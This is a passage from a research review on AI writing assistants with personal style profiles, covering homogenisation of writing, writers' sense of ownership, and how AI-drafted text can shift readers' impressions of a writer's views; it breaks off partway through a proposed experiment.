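Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an ordinary AI assistant. Those who had it write much of their text rated their essays as less in their own voice than people without access did, but were about as satisfied with the result. This comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose how much to use the assistant, and people who care less about voice may have used it more.

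### Do writers become more alike?

A model that changes everyone's writing homogenises it only if it moves everyone's style towards the same place. Abdulhai and colleagues found that this happened with the student essays. The students' revisions went in many directions, but all three models moved the essays in the same direction, into a region of the measurement space that no human essay had occupied.

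The largest study is by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, who published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, Reddit stories and political speeches. They also had three older models rewrite thousands of human texts. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, and 87% of them scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning.

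The rewritten texts also revealed less about their authors. Programs that guess personal characteristics from writing became six percentage points less accurate on average. Some clues became weaker, such as the link between pronouns and extraversion, but others remained, such as the link between social words and gender.

Some writers start further from the AI's default style than others, so they have more to lose. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some had an ordinary autocomplete tool running on GPT-4o, whose most common suggestions for the food and festival essays included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

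The AI suggestions made the Indian participants' essays more like the Americans'. Some of the changes were in subject matter, as when a writer accepted a suggested Western food. But Agarwal and colleagues also found changes in how people wrote. Indian participants described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. They took about half of their text from the tool, compared with 42% for the Americans. They also had to modify its suggestions more often, and each one they accepted saved them less time than it saved the Americans.

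In a preliminary check, the researchers noticed that the tool switched to Indian suggestions once the text contained some Indian context. This modestly supports personalisation, since a profile could supply such context from the first word.

Some evidence suggests that the wider effect on published writing is more complicated. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared English online news from 2018 and 2024. Words typical of language models had become more common, but one measure of vocabulary diversity had also risen. Journalists could all pick up the same few fashionable words while the rest of their vocabulary stayed as varied as before.

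### Does personalisation keep writers distinct?

Defenders of style profiles say the profiles counter homogenisation. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by giving some writers a style-matched assistant and others an ordinary one, then comparing how much the texts varied within each group. The argument currently depends on theory and indirect evidence.

The theory comes from Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. In their mathematical model, each writer has a preferred style but gradually adapts to an AI assistant, which in turn learns from what people write. If everyone conforms to the assistant equally strongly, the difference that eventually remains between any two writers is

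final difference = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ) × difference between their preferred styles

Here λ is how strongly writers conform to the assistant, from 0 to 1, and ρ is how much the assistant learns from the individual writer rather than from everybody. If λ is 0.6, only 40% of the original difference remains with no personalisation (ρ = 0), about 57% remains with ρ at 0.5, and all of it remains with full personalisation (ρ = 1).

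The formula helps explain why personalisation might work, but its assumptions favour the assistant. In the model, the assistant keeps learning until none of its default style is left. The imitation tests suggest that real assistants retain some of that style, at least when they learn from samples in a prompt. Thejaswi and colleagues also treat each writer's preferred style as fixed, so an assistant that held someone to an old style would count as a success.

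The experiment closest to this question is by Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*. They had 331 people write a marketing campaign with an AI assistant, and scored each campaign by how much it differed from the average one. The personalised assistant was given information about the user's psychological traits, marketing experience and way of working, but did not imitate the user's style. Campaigns written with it scored 52.3 for distinctiveness, practically the same as the 53.7 for those written with a generic assistant.

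Kelley and colleagues nevertheless see personalisation as a way to counter homogenisation, because it made the top third of campaigns by quality about 20 points more distinctive. But if average distinctiveness did not rise, the other campaigns presumably became less distinctive. This is weak support for the defenders' claim, and it is weaker still because the tool had no style profile.

In the imitation tests, Maier and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise Opus's imitations, then tested it on GPT-5.5's. It would still rank a GPT-5.5 draft as more machine-like than a human text about 91% of the time. The drafts imitated 81 people and came from two companies' models, yet they had something recognisable in common. A writing sample in the prompt seems to add some of the person's style to the model's default style without fully replacing it.

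Fine-tuning may match a writer's style more closely than prompting does. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models, which also relied less on clichés. If profiles can keep writers distinct, fine-tuning looks more promising than pasting samples into a prompt, at least for people who have written several books.

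## Do writers feel that the text is theirs?

Even if a draft closely matches Ruth's style, she may not feel that it is hers. The idea of psychological ownership comes from research on organisations, where people can feel possessive about a project that legally belongs to their employer. Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, name three sources of the feeling: controlling the thing, knowing it intimately, and investing oneself in it. If Ruth writes her condolence letter unaided, she has all three, because she decides what goes in, knows why each sentence is there, and spends most of an evening on it. If she types some bullet points and the tool writes the letter, she has less of each.

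A style profile doesn't obviously restore any of them. Ruth has no more control over a draft in her style than over a generic one, and she has done no more work on it. The profile might help by making the draft feel familiar, because it uses phrases she has used for years. Zhang and colleagues also appeal to the theory of self-extension, which holds that possessions and creations can become part of a person's sense of self. On that theory, Ruth should find it easier to claim a sentence as her own if it sounds like her.

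### Measuring the feeling

Zhang and colleagues took their four questions from *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024). The questions cover ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. One is "How much ownership do you feel over the content of your writing?", answered from 1 (none) to 7 (full). Joshi and Vogel averaged the answers, which seems reasonable because people who scored high on one question nearly always scored high on the others.

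*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* relies mainly on a different question: "To whom should this text belong?" Participants answered on a slider from "me" to "AI". On this scale, a writer can't report a strong sense of ownership without denying the AI a share. Because the question says "should", participants may also have answered according to what they think is fair rather than what they feel.

Neither measure shows whether the writer endorses the text. Ruth could feel that a clumsy letter is entirely hers but wish she had said something else, or fully agree with a verse in a shop-bought card without feeling that it is hers.

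### Postcards from New York

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* reports an early test of whether personalisation makes a difference. In July 2022, the researchers asked 30 people to answer 18 questions in writing, on subjects such as their favourite holiday, and to upload five of their old texts. Half of them got postcards written by a copy of GPT-3, then a leading language model, that the researchers had fine-tuned on their writing. The other half got postcards from the ordinary model, but the researchers told them that these were personalised too.

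Everyone then produced four postcards to a friend, as if from a trip to New York. They wrote one themselves. For another, they could change up to 30 words of an AI draft. They chose one from three AI drafts and accepted one AI draft unchanged. They posted all four on a blog-style website and typed an author's name into a blank field.

Participants felt much less ownership of all three AI postcards than of the one they had written. Fine-tuning made no detectable difference. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if personalisation had no effect as if it had one, which is only weak evidence that it had none.

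The paper also concludes that having more influence over a text increases ownership, but its results are mixed. People felt more in control when they could edit a draft than when they could only choose or accept one, yet their ownership scores did not differ reliably between the three AI methods. People who felt more in control did report more ownership, even after allowing for the method. This is a correlation, so feeling in control may produce ownership, or people who like a postcard may report more of both.

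The test of personalisation was also weak because the fine-tuned postcards were not much closer to people's own writing than the ordinary ones were. On a 0-to-1 measure of vocabulary shared with the participants' own answers, the fine-tuned postcards scored 0.77 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Participants also rated whether the postcard they had simply accepted used words they would normally use. The fine-tuned postcards averaged 5.1 out of 7 and the ordinary ones 4.2. The researchers acknowledge that they had less training text than OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, recommended.

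Both groups also believed that their postcards were personalised. The experiment therefore compares real style-matching with a false promise of it, and has no group that knew its assistant was generic. If believing in the personalisation is enough to increase people's sense of ownership, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

### The AI ghostwriter effect

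Most participants felt that the AI postcards belonged to the AI, but they signed them anyway. For each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI in the author field. The researchers call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

They looked for the effect again in December 2022 with 96 new participants. Each person received two postcards and was told that an AI had written one and a person called Sasha the other. Sasha did not exist, and GPT-3 had written all the postcards, personalized only by the name in the greeting. This time, participants picked the author from a menu that included the AI, Sasha and themselves.

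| Supposed ghostwriter | Author field | People who named the ghostwriter |
|---|---|---|
| AI (first study) | Blank | 6–7 of 30 (20–23%) |
| AI (second study) | Menu | 71 of 96 (74%) |
| Sasha (second study) | Menu | 79 of 96 (82%) |

When the form listed the AI as a possible author, most people named it, though a quarter still left it out. Many people in the first study may have typed their own name because that is what people usually put in an author field. The ghostwriter effect clearly depends a lot on how researchers ask about authorship, but the list may not explain the whole difference between the studies, which had different participants and slightly different tasks.

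The researchers also conclude that people credit an AI less readily than a human ghostwriter. The gap was only eight people out of 96, and the reported test statistic (31.92) can't have come from these counts, which could give 8 at most. Participants felt slightly more ownership when they thought the AI had written the postcard than when they thought Sasha had. Feeling less ownership correlated only weakly (0.24) with naming the AI, so bylines and feelings of ownership are poor guides to each other.

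The researchers also asked whether people should have to disclose help from an AI or a human ghostwriter. Those who saw no need to disclose an AI's help often described it as a tool, and one compared it to Word. Two participants gave reasons more relevant to style profiles. In the first study, one thought an AI text needed no label, "especially if it reflects who you are". In the second, one leaned against requiring disclosure of a human ghostwriter's help because they had supplied examples of their own writing style. Both mistakenly believed that their text had been matched to their style, and that belief alone seems to have made it feel more acceptable not to mention the ghostwriter.

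### One sentence at a time

The participants in the postcard studies mostly judged complete texts that a machine had written. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which they ran in late 2025 and published in January 2026, people did most of the writing themselves. Each of the 176 participants wrote three texts of at least 200 words:

1. An email proposing a business partnership, with no AI.
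2. A proposal for a new project feature, with generic AI suggestions.
3. A cover letter, with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style and tone coach.

Half the participants first uploaded a sample of their writing. GPT-4o summarised each sample's style in five points, and the editor included this profile whenever that participant asked for a suggestion. The other half used the same editor without a profile.

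People felt less ownership of the aided texts than of the unaided email, by 1.03 points for the proposal and 0.85 points for the cover letter on the 7-point scale. But they were more satisfied with their writing in the aided texts, with averages of about 5.4 for the proposal and 5.6 for the cover letter, compared with 4.8 for the email. They also found the aided tasks about 0.9 points less demanding.

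Averaged over all three tasks, people with a style profile scored 0.43 points higher on ownership than people without one. That average includes the email, which people wrote without AI, so there were no suggestions for a profile to make more familiar. Dividing 0.43 by the losses gives 42% for the proposal (0.43 / 1.03) and 51% for the cover letter (0.43 / 0.85), but these percentages may not match how much of the loss a profile recovered on each task.

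The study's appendix allows a better calculation because it gives the profile's effect for each task and how far ownership fell in each group compared with the unaided email.

| Task | Gain with a profile | Fall without a profile | Fall with a profile | Share of the fall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, no AI | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Proposal | 0.34 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 21% |
| Cover letter | 0.86 | 1.23 | 0.47 | 62% |

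The gain for the email is small enough to be chance, which suggests that the two groups were similar to begin with and that providing a writing sample doesn't make people feel more ownership of everything they write. The gain for the proposal could also be chance. The profile clearly helped only with the cover letter, where it recovered about three-fifths of the loss.

The increase in AI-written text needs the same correction. Zhang and colleagues report that a profile raised the AI's share of the text by about 5 percentage points, again averaged over all three tasks. The email contained no AI text, so the AI's share in the other two must have risen by about 7 points on average, from roughly 26% to 33%.

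The appendix tables also appear to treat all 528 texts as independent, although each person wrote three. That would make the overall gain of 0.43 look more certain than it is. This problem matters less for the cover letter result, because that comparison uses one text per person.

### What the profile may have done

The experiment can't show why the profile helped with the cover letter and not clearly with the proposal, because it paired each kind of help with a different genre. Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that a coach like Emma may work better when she knows the writer's style. Style might instead matter more in a cover letter because people describe themselves there, whatever kind of help they get.

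Only the personalised group supplied a writing sample, and its members could presumably guess why. They may have felt more ownership because they expected the suggestions to sound like them, or because they had contributed to the tool. The result for the unaided email doesn't rule this out, because expectations about a tool would matter only when people used it. A fairer test would collect a sample from everyone but personalise the tool for only half the participants.

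In a similar study, Ahmed and colleagues had 300 people choose a goal, such as walking more, and gave most of them a small app that a language model had built for it. Everyone answered three questions about their interests and motivations, but the model saw the answers only in the personalised groups. People felt about 0.4 standard deviations more ownership of an app built from their answers than of one built without them. Both groups had put in the same effort, which suggests that personalisation can increase ownership apart from the effort of supplying information. However, the apps reflected people's interests rather than their style, and this was one of many exploratory comparisons. The advantage also disappeared in a group that received personalised apps and could ask for revisions.

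Some examples from Zhang and colleagues raise doubts about whether the profile captured style. One participant had uploaded a short story about gardening, and the resulting cover letter described better user engagement as "akin to breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". The tool seems to have picked up the story's subject, or at least its imagery, and used it where few applicants would. Another participant had uploaded a personal statement for graduate school and got "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact". The researchers present this as a good match for formal, aspirational prose, but it also sounds a lot like a language model's default style.

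That second sample was in nearly the same genre as the cover letter, which may have helped. If people tend to upload something like an application, a profile based on it will suit a cover letter better than a software proposal. Ruth's tool would have the same problem if most of her ten years of email were about trains and meetings.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

The simplest explanation is that the postcard study was small, with only 15 people in each personalisation group. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of about half a standard deviation for cover letters, and a comparison between two groups of 15 would miss an effect that large about seven times in ten. The null result from 2022 is therefore weak evidence against the later finding.

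The models also differ. GPT-3 learned each person's style from a small amount of training text, whereas GPT-4o was given a written description of the style and was much better at following instructions. Given the examples above, though, the later tool may not have matched people's styles more closely.

I would expect the amount of text to matter more than the model, but a study would have to vary both to settle it.

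People received complete postcards and could change at most 30 words. In the later experiment, each suggestion was a single sentence in a text the participant was already writing, and participants wrote about 70% of the finished text themselves. Writers may easily accept a familiar-sounding sentence as their own when they wrote the sentences around it, while a whole postcard may not feel like theirs whatever its style.

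The later experiment also compared people who had supplied a sample with people who had not, whereas everyone in the postcard study thought their text was personalised. If that belief accounts for part of the benefit, only the later experiment could have detected its effect.

Results from GhostWriter, the editor that learns a user's style and lets her correct its description of that style, are not encouraging either. Joshi and Vogel point out that ownership was the lowest-scoring measure and the one on which users differed most.

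Together, these studies modestly support the idea that a profile increases writers' sense of ownership when they do most of the writing and the tool adds short passages. There is no good evidence that it does so when the tool writes the whole text. Ruth's profile might therefore make a letter feel more like hers when she is stuck after "I keep thinking about" and the tool continues the sentence, but make little difference when the tool drafts the whole letter from her bullet points.

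Both experiments also asked people to write about made-up experiences. The postcards described a trip they hadn't taken, and the cover letter was for an invented applicant to an invented firm. Ruth did spend those summers at the lake, and her memories might make a drafted letter feel more like hers, or make her more sensitive to a sentence that gets them slightly wrong.

### Five design patterns

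Zhang and colleagues recommend five design patterns, drawn from their editor, for tools that aim to preserve authorship. They acknowledge that they did not test each pattern separately.

| Pattern | How the editor applies it | Did the experiment vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Help on demand | It suggests nothing until the writer clicks a button | No |
| Small suggestions | It offers one sentence at a time | No |
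| Voice anchoring | It fits suggestions to a style profile | Yes, at random |
| A persona that coaches | Emma helps with tone and audience and isn't presented as a co-author | Only together with the genre |
| Visible AI text | Suggestions stay grey until the writer accepts them | No |

The experiment therefore offers direct evidence only for voice anchoring. It gives little reason to think that a persona helps by itself. Among people without a profile, ownership fell by 1.23 points with Emma and 1.15 points with the generic assistant, although this comparison is also unreliable because the genres differed.

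Other research supports the pattern for small suggestions. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites an experiment in which suggesting whole paragraphs improved the writing but reduced ownership. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites another in which people felt more ownership when they had written a larger share of the text themselves. This makes the results for style profiles more surprising, because people with a profile felt more ownership while writing a smaller share.

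The evidence on giving help only when writers ask for it is less direct. Joshi and Vogel describe a study by Lehmann and colleagues in which people felt more ownership when they had to accept each suggestion than when the tool inserted its text automatically. This supports letting writers decide whether to use a suggestion, but it doesn't show that waiting for them to ask is better than offering suggestions they can ignore.

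*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* mentions a tool that tracked which passages came from the AI. Showing writers this information increased their sense of ownership, apparently because it made them think about what the AI had contributed. In the editor that Zhang and colleagues built, however, an accepted suggestion turns black like the rest of the text, so a writer who returns to her draft the next day can't see which sentences were hers.

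### Comments instead of rewrites

A tool can also leave more of the writing to the user. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) had 22 people revise essays in Microsoft Word with two kinds of AI feedback. One came through an ordinary chat window, and the other came as short comments attached to particular passages.

People using the chat window often pasted in long rewritten passages. When correcting grammar and style, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time, compared with 35 when they worked from comments. One participant admitted to having "just copy-pasted the whole revised essay" from the chat. People working from comments agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision and had been in control of it.

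They also found the work harder, with average mental demand rising from 52 to 81 out of 100. The participants were revising someone else's essays, so Lou and colleagues measured ownership of the revision rather than of the whole text. Still, the difference in ownership was large, and it did not depend on matching anyone's style.

### Longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel tested whether people feel more ownership of a text when they give the AI a longer prompt. In their first experiment, 31 people worked on stories of 150 to 200 words, each based on three given nouns. Each person wrote one story themselves and had GPT-3.5 write the others from prompts of different lengths.

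| What the participant wrote | Average ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 6.29 |

Longer prompts contained more of the plot, and the resulting stories resembled them more closely. Lengthening the prompt from 3 words to at least 150 closed about 62% of the gap between the least guided AI story and the participant's own. This change is much larger than any researchers have found from a style profile, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

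The benefit then levelled off. In a second experiment with 34 people, prompts of 200 to 250 words gave writers no greater sense of ownership than prompts of 150 to 200. Their prompts were longer than the finished story, yet they still felt that it was less theirs than a story they had written directly. Supplying the plot and doing plenty of work evidently don't make up for having the AI write the sentences.

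Given that result, Ruth could probably feel more ownership of her drafted letter if she gave the tool a page of memories instead of four bullet points. But by then she would have written most of a letter herself, and she might do better to send what she wrote.

Few people write long prompts unless encouraged to. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short prompts inconvenient to submit. In one version, people had to hold down the submit button for up to 60 seconds. In another, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Longer prompts required less holding or sliding, and a prompt of 150 words required none.

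Among 29 participants, the median prompt grew from 15 words with a normal button to 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. The median ownership score rose from 28 out of 100 with the normal button to 41 with the delay and 48 with the slider. Everyone used the normal button first, so practice may explain part of the increase.

In a follow-up with 30 other people, the AI also suggested details they might add, such as how the characters' relationship affected the story. With the delay or the slider, the median prompt length rose to about 150 words, but people's sense of ownership was not reliably higher than in the first experiment. Across both experiments, how mentally demanding people found the task predicted their sense of ownership better than how much they wrote.

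Only some of that effort went into thinking about the story. More than half of the first group did not lengthen their prompt after first trying the slider, and most of these people then had to pump the slider to submit what they had. One participant said that moving it "felt like work" and that this had slightly deepened their connection to the story. Moving a slider doesn't change what a story says, so a tool can apparently make people feel more ownership of a text without giving them more say in it.

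## Can writers tell when a text misrepresents them?

Suppose the draft of Ruth's letter includes the line saying that the summers at the lake got her through a hard time. The line is in her style and seems about right, so she leaves it in. Her approval shows that the letter represents her only if a writer's approval is good evidence that a text reflects their voice and views.

Two sets of experiments published in 2026 tested whether writers can tell when a text misrepresents them, one for voice and the other mainly for views. Both used ordinary assistants with no style profile, so they can't show directly how well Ruth would judge a draft from her assistant, which has learned her style.

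### Editing a draft until it sounds right

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment whose data Maier and colleagues later reused. Each of the 81 participants wrote two personal texts alone and noted some made-up details for four more texts. The model o4-mini turned each set of notes into a draft of about 150 words, which the participant edited to reflect their own style.

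The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

g = (average A − average B) / standard deviation

Editing raised the drafts' average similarity to the writer's unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56. The scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so the effect size g, which includes a small correction for small samples, was about 0.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average edited draft was more like its writer's own work than about 71% of the unedited drafts were.

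| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| **Measured by a style embedding** | |
| Similarity to the person's unaided writing, after editing compared with before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to AI text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the person's unaided writing, compared with its similarity to AI text | −1.43 |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited compared with unaided | 1.42 |
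| **Judged by the writers** | |
| How well the text captures their style, edited compared with the AI draft | 0.56 |
| How well the text captures their style, edited compared with unaided | 0.01 |

Participants' edited texts resembled their own unaided writing more than other people's, so participants were adding their own style, not just making the drafts sound more human. But the edited texts still scored about 0.69 for similarity to AI text and only 0.57 for similarity to the person's own writing. Different people's edited texts were also much more alike than their unaided texts.

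The writers didn't notice this gap. On average, they thought their edited drafts captured their style as well as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings of the AI drafts and edited versions correlated only weakly with measured similarity (r = 0.244) and accounted for about 6% of the variation in the measured scores.

### Who is wrong about the style?

One explanation is that people look for a few well-known signs of AI writing and miss the rest. Participants removed 23% of the 254 em dashes in their drafts. Words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared dozens of times in the AI drafts and at most once in the unaided texts. But participants removed each of these words only twice, out of about 15 to 30 appearances in the drafts they could edit.

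One participant edited wedding vows, changing "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and "quick wit" to "love". These changes might matter a lot to the couple, but the text's measured similarity to the participant's own writing fell slightly. Another participant, editing an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant, switched to British spelling and admitted to causing "a bit of a scene". That text's similarity rose by 0.20.

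The other explanation is that the writers were right about what matters to them, and the embedding measures something else. One participant added two lines to a draft, leaving out the spaces after two commas and misspelling "another", and the draft's similarity score rose from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected these slips, the score fell to 0.70. The participant never put a space after a comma in their unaided texts either, so the habit helps to identify them, but they might not consider it part of their voice.

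The embedding is also imperfect. When matching one unaided text to another by the same person among 81 candidates, it ranked the right one first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Baumler and colleagues also had to compare texts written for different tasks, which may have made the edited drafts seem less similar to the writers' own style than they were.

The experiment therefore shows that writers' judgments differ from the results of a good style measure, but not which is wrong. The difference still matters for personalised tools. Baumler and colleagues point out that people judging imitations of their own style may need extra feedback because their intuitions may be unreliable.

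*PersonalBench* (2026) compared several ways of imitating 50 authors. When a language model checked the imitations for five of each author's traits, some methods seemed to do better than others. But on an embedding measure, every method's imitations resembled their target author less than texts by two randomly chosen real authors resembled each other. The language model was a poor substitute for a human reader, since it recognised only 30% of the authors' real posts as theirs. Still, a text can apparently have several of a writer's recognisable habits without being close to her overall style.

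### What readers infer about the writer

Researchers can check whether a text misrepresents a writer's views by comparing it with what she says she believes. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their opinions on three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants gave a rating from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between the two versions.

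People edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%. They had already written their own, so choosing the AI's saved them no effort. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

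Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 characteristics, without knowing that AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues left out the cases in which writers had preferred their own version, so the results describe texts that people could plausibly have sent. Raters perceived writers differently on all 29 characteristics when AI had helped them. The researchers had also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes, on a scale where 50 meant ambivalent.

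| Change in readers' impressions | Size (points out of 100) | Writers' acceptance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | 22.7 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | 9.0 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | 8.3 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their opinion | 4.3 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought the writers were more confident (7.4 points), more optimistic (9.5) and less angry (3.2). The AI paragraphs made writers seem more privileged. The odds of readers placing a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as great, and the odds of a higher income bracket were 4.4 times as great. Readers were also slightly more likely to think the writer was White.

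A 4.3-point shift in extremity is small, and a reader of a single paragraph might not notice it. But it went in a direction most writers said they didn't want, and they approved the paragraphs anyway.

AI help doesn't always push writers towards extremes. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, essays were 69% more likely to take no side on whether money leads to happiness when the assistant wrote much of the text than when the writer had no access to it. The two results may differ because Röttger's participants gave the model an opinion to express, while someone who asks for an essay on money and happiness may give it only a question. In both experiments, a writer's position could change without her deciding to change it.

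### Why people approve texts that misrepresent them

People may not know that AI can change how they come across, so Röttger and colleagues tested warnings about this with 669 new writers. Some of them had to acknowledge a warning before they edited the AI paragraph, and again before they chose a version. The warnings mentioned changes that earlier participants had disliked (such as seeming more extreme), changes they had liked (such as seeming clearer), or both. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

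Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, and that writers may be accepting some distortion in return for clearer prose. However, a general warning doesn't tell a writer whether her own paragraph exaggerates, or in which sentence, so she might believe the warning and still think her paragraph is fine. The experiment shows that this kind of warning doesn't help, but people might respond differently if the tool highlighted the sentence where it had removed a "perhaps".

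Interviews suggest another reason. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media's effect on society using an assistant set to favour one side. Immediately afterwards, the researchers replayed each session and asked the writer about particular moments. Participants often accepted a suggestion because they agreed with it, or merely because it didn't contradict anything they planned to say. One had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

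This is a much lower standard than endorsement. A writer could agree with every sentence in a text and still think it emphasised the wrong things or left out what she most wanted to say. The participants nevertheless felt in control, because they could always reject a suggestion or change it later. One noticed during the replay that they had moved away from their original neutral position, but "was fine with it".

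Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text copied from the AI. The assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so some of this link could come from people's writing shaping the suggestions.

People can even endorse the opposite of what they have just said. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a Swedish experiment in which 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements. They then read some of the statements aloud and explained their answers. A hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the statements, for instance by changing "forbidden" to "permitted", but left the ratings unchanged. Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69%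 accepted at least one. Many went on to argue for the reversed view. In a later experiment on election issues, described in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), people detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

The trick probably worked partly because people were looking at their own pen marks. Ruth might trust a draft in her own style for the same reason, although nobody would be trying to fool her. But people may keep some trace of their original view. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), which describes a similar experiment in Argentina, found that participants were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Their voting intentions didn't change. If Ruth approves a sentence but feels slightly unsure about it, her doubt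 may be more informative than her approval.

### Fixing the model instead

If writers don't catch the distortion, developers could try to prevent it. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to keep models from making people seem more extreme, using another 769 writers. This time, the models always worked from bullet points. Without any intervention, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

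One method added a 113-word instruction that explained the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's stance. With this instruction, the distortion was 6.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The other method had the model write several candidate paragraphs and picked one automatically. The researchers had trained two further models on the ratings from the main study. One predicted how readers would place a candidate paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposal) to 100 (strongly for it). The other used the bullet points to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The system then compared how far each prediction was from the neutral midpoint:

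d = |candidate − 50| − |writer − 50|

If d is positive, the candidate is more extreme than the writer, and its penalty is 0.688 × d. If d is negative, the candidate is more moderate, and its penalty is 0.448 times the size of d. The weights match the proportions of writers who had objected to each kind of change. The system picks the candidate with the smallest penalty.

Suppose the writer's own paragraph has a predicted position of 70. A candidate at 80 has a d of 30 − 20 = 10 and a penalty of about 6.9. A candidate at 58 has a d of 8 − 20 = −12 and a penalty of about 5.4. The system would choose the candidate at 58, even though it is further from 70, because people mind seeming too extreme more than seeming too moderate.

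This method cut the distortion by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers liked the results less, preferring the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected paragraphs also did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable. Readers tend to see these qualities together, so a paragraph that makes someone sound surer of her opinion is likely to make the opinion sound stronger too.

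This is a problem for assistants such as CIPHER, which treat light editing as approval. CIPHER would have counted most of the paragraphs in the main study as successes if it had produced them.

The changes can also affect how readers behave. In a follow-up with 802 readers, each reader could send up to 20 pence to a paragraph's supposed author. The money was tripled, and the author could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more on average when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another follow-up with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive, moving readers' opinions by an extra 1.41 points out of 100.

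Both effects were largest for the AI paragraphs that changed readers' impressions most. When the change was small, the AI paragraphs were no more persuasive than the writers' own. But Röttger and colleagues formed these groups by comparing each AI paragraph with the writer's version, so the pairs that differed most in impression may be those in which the writer's version was weakest.

### What a style profile might change

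In these experiments, the distortion was smaller when the model had more of the person's own writing. Readers' impressions moved by 10.2 points on average when the model started from a bare rating, 9.8 when it started from bullet points, and 4.5 when it rewrote the person's full paragraph. A defender of personalised tools could reasonably cite this as support, since a style profile would give the model more information about the writer in every case. If Ruth usually hedges, a tool that copies her hedging should make her sound less certain, and therefore probably less extreme. However, a full paragraph also contains more of the writer's argument, which may explain the improvement better than its style does.

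A critic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. People who relied heavily on the assistant in Abdulhai's experiment could tell that their essays were less in their own voice. A style profile could remove that warning sign without preventing the change in opinion. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it was designed to measure ownership, effort and quality, not whether the text still represented the writer's views. Bhat and colleagues mention research suggesting that people feel more in control when AI suggestions reflect their own voice, and participants in Bhat's study felt in control while the assistant was steering them.

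The two predictions are compatible, because a profile could make distortions both rarer and harder to notice. Suppose an ordinary assistant misrepresents a writer in 40 of 100 draft letters and she catches half of those, so she sends 20 that misrepresent her. If a personalised assistant misrepresents her in only 25 of 100 but she catches just five, she still sends 20.

### An experiment that would decide

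To settle this, researchers would need to measure how often a profile prevents distortion, and separately how often writers notice the distortion that remains. They could do it in one study:

1. Collect writing samples from everyone, and have each person record their views on several subjects, how sure they are, and their main reasons.
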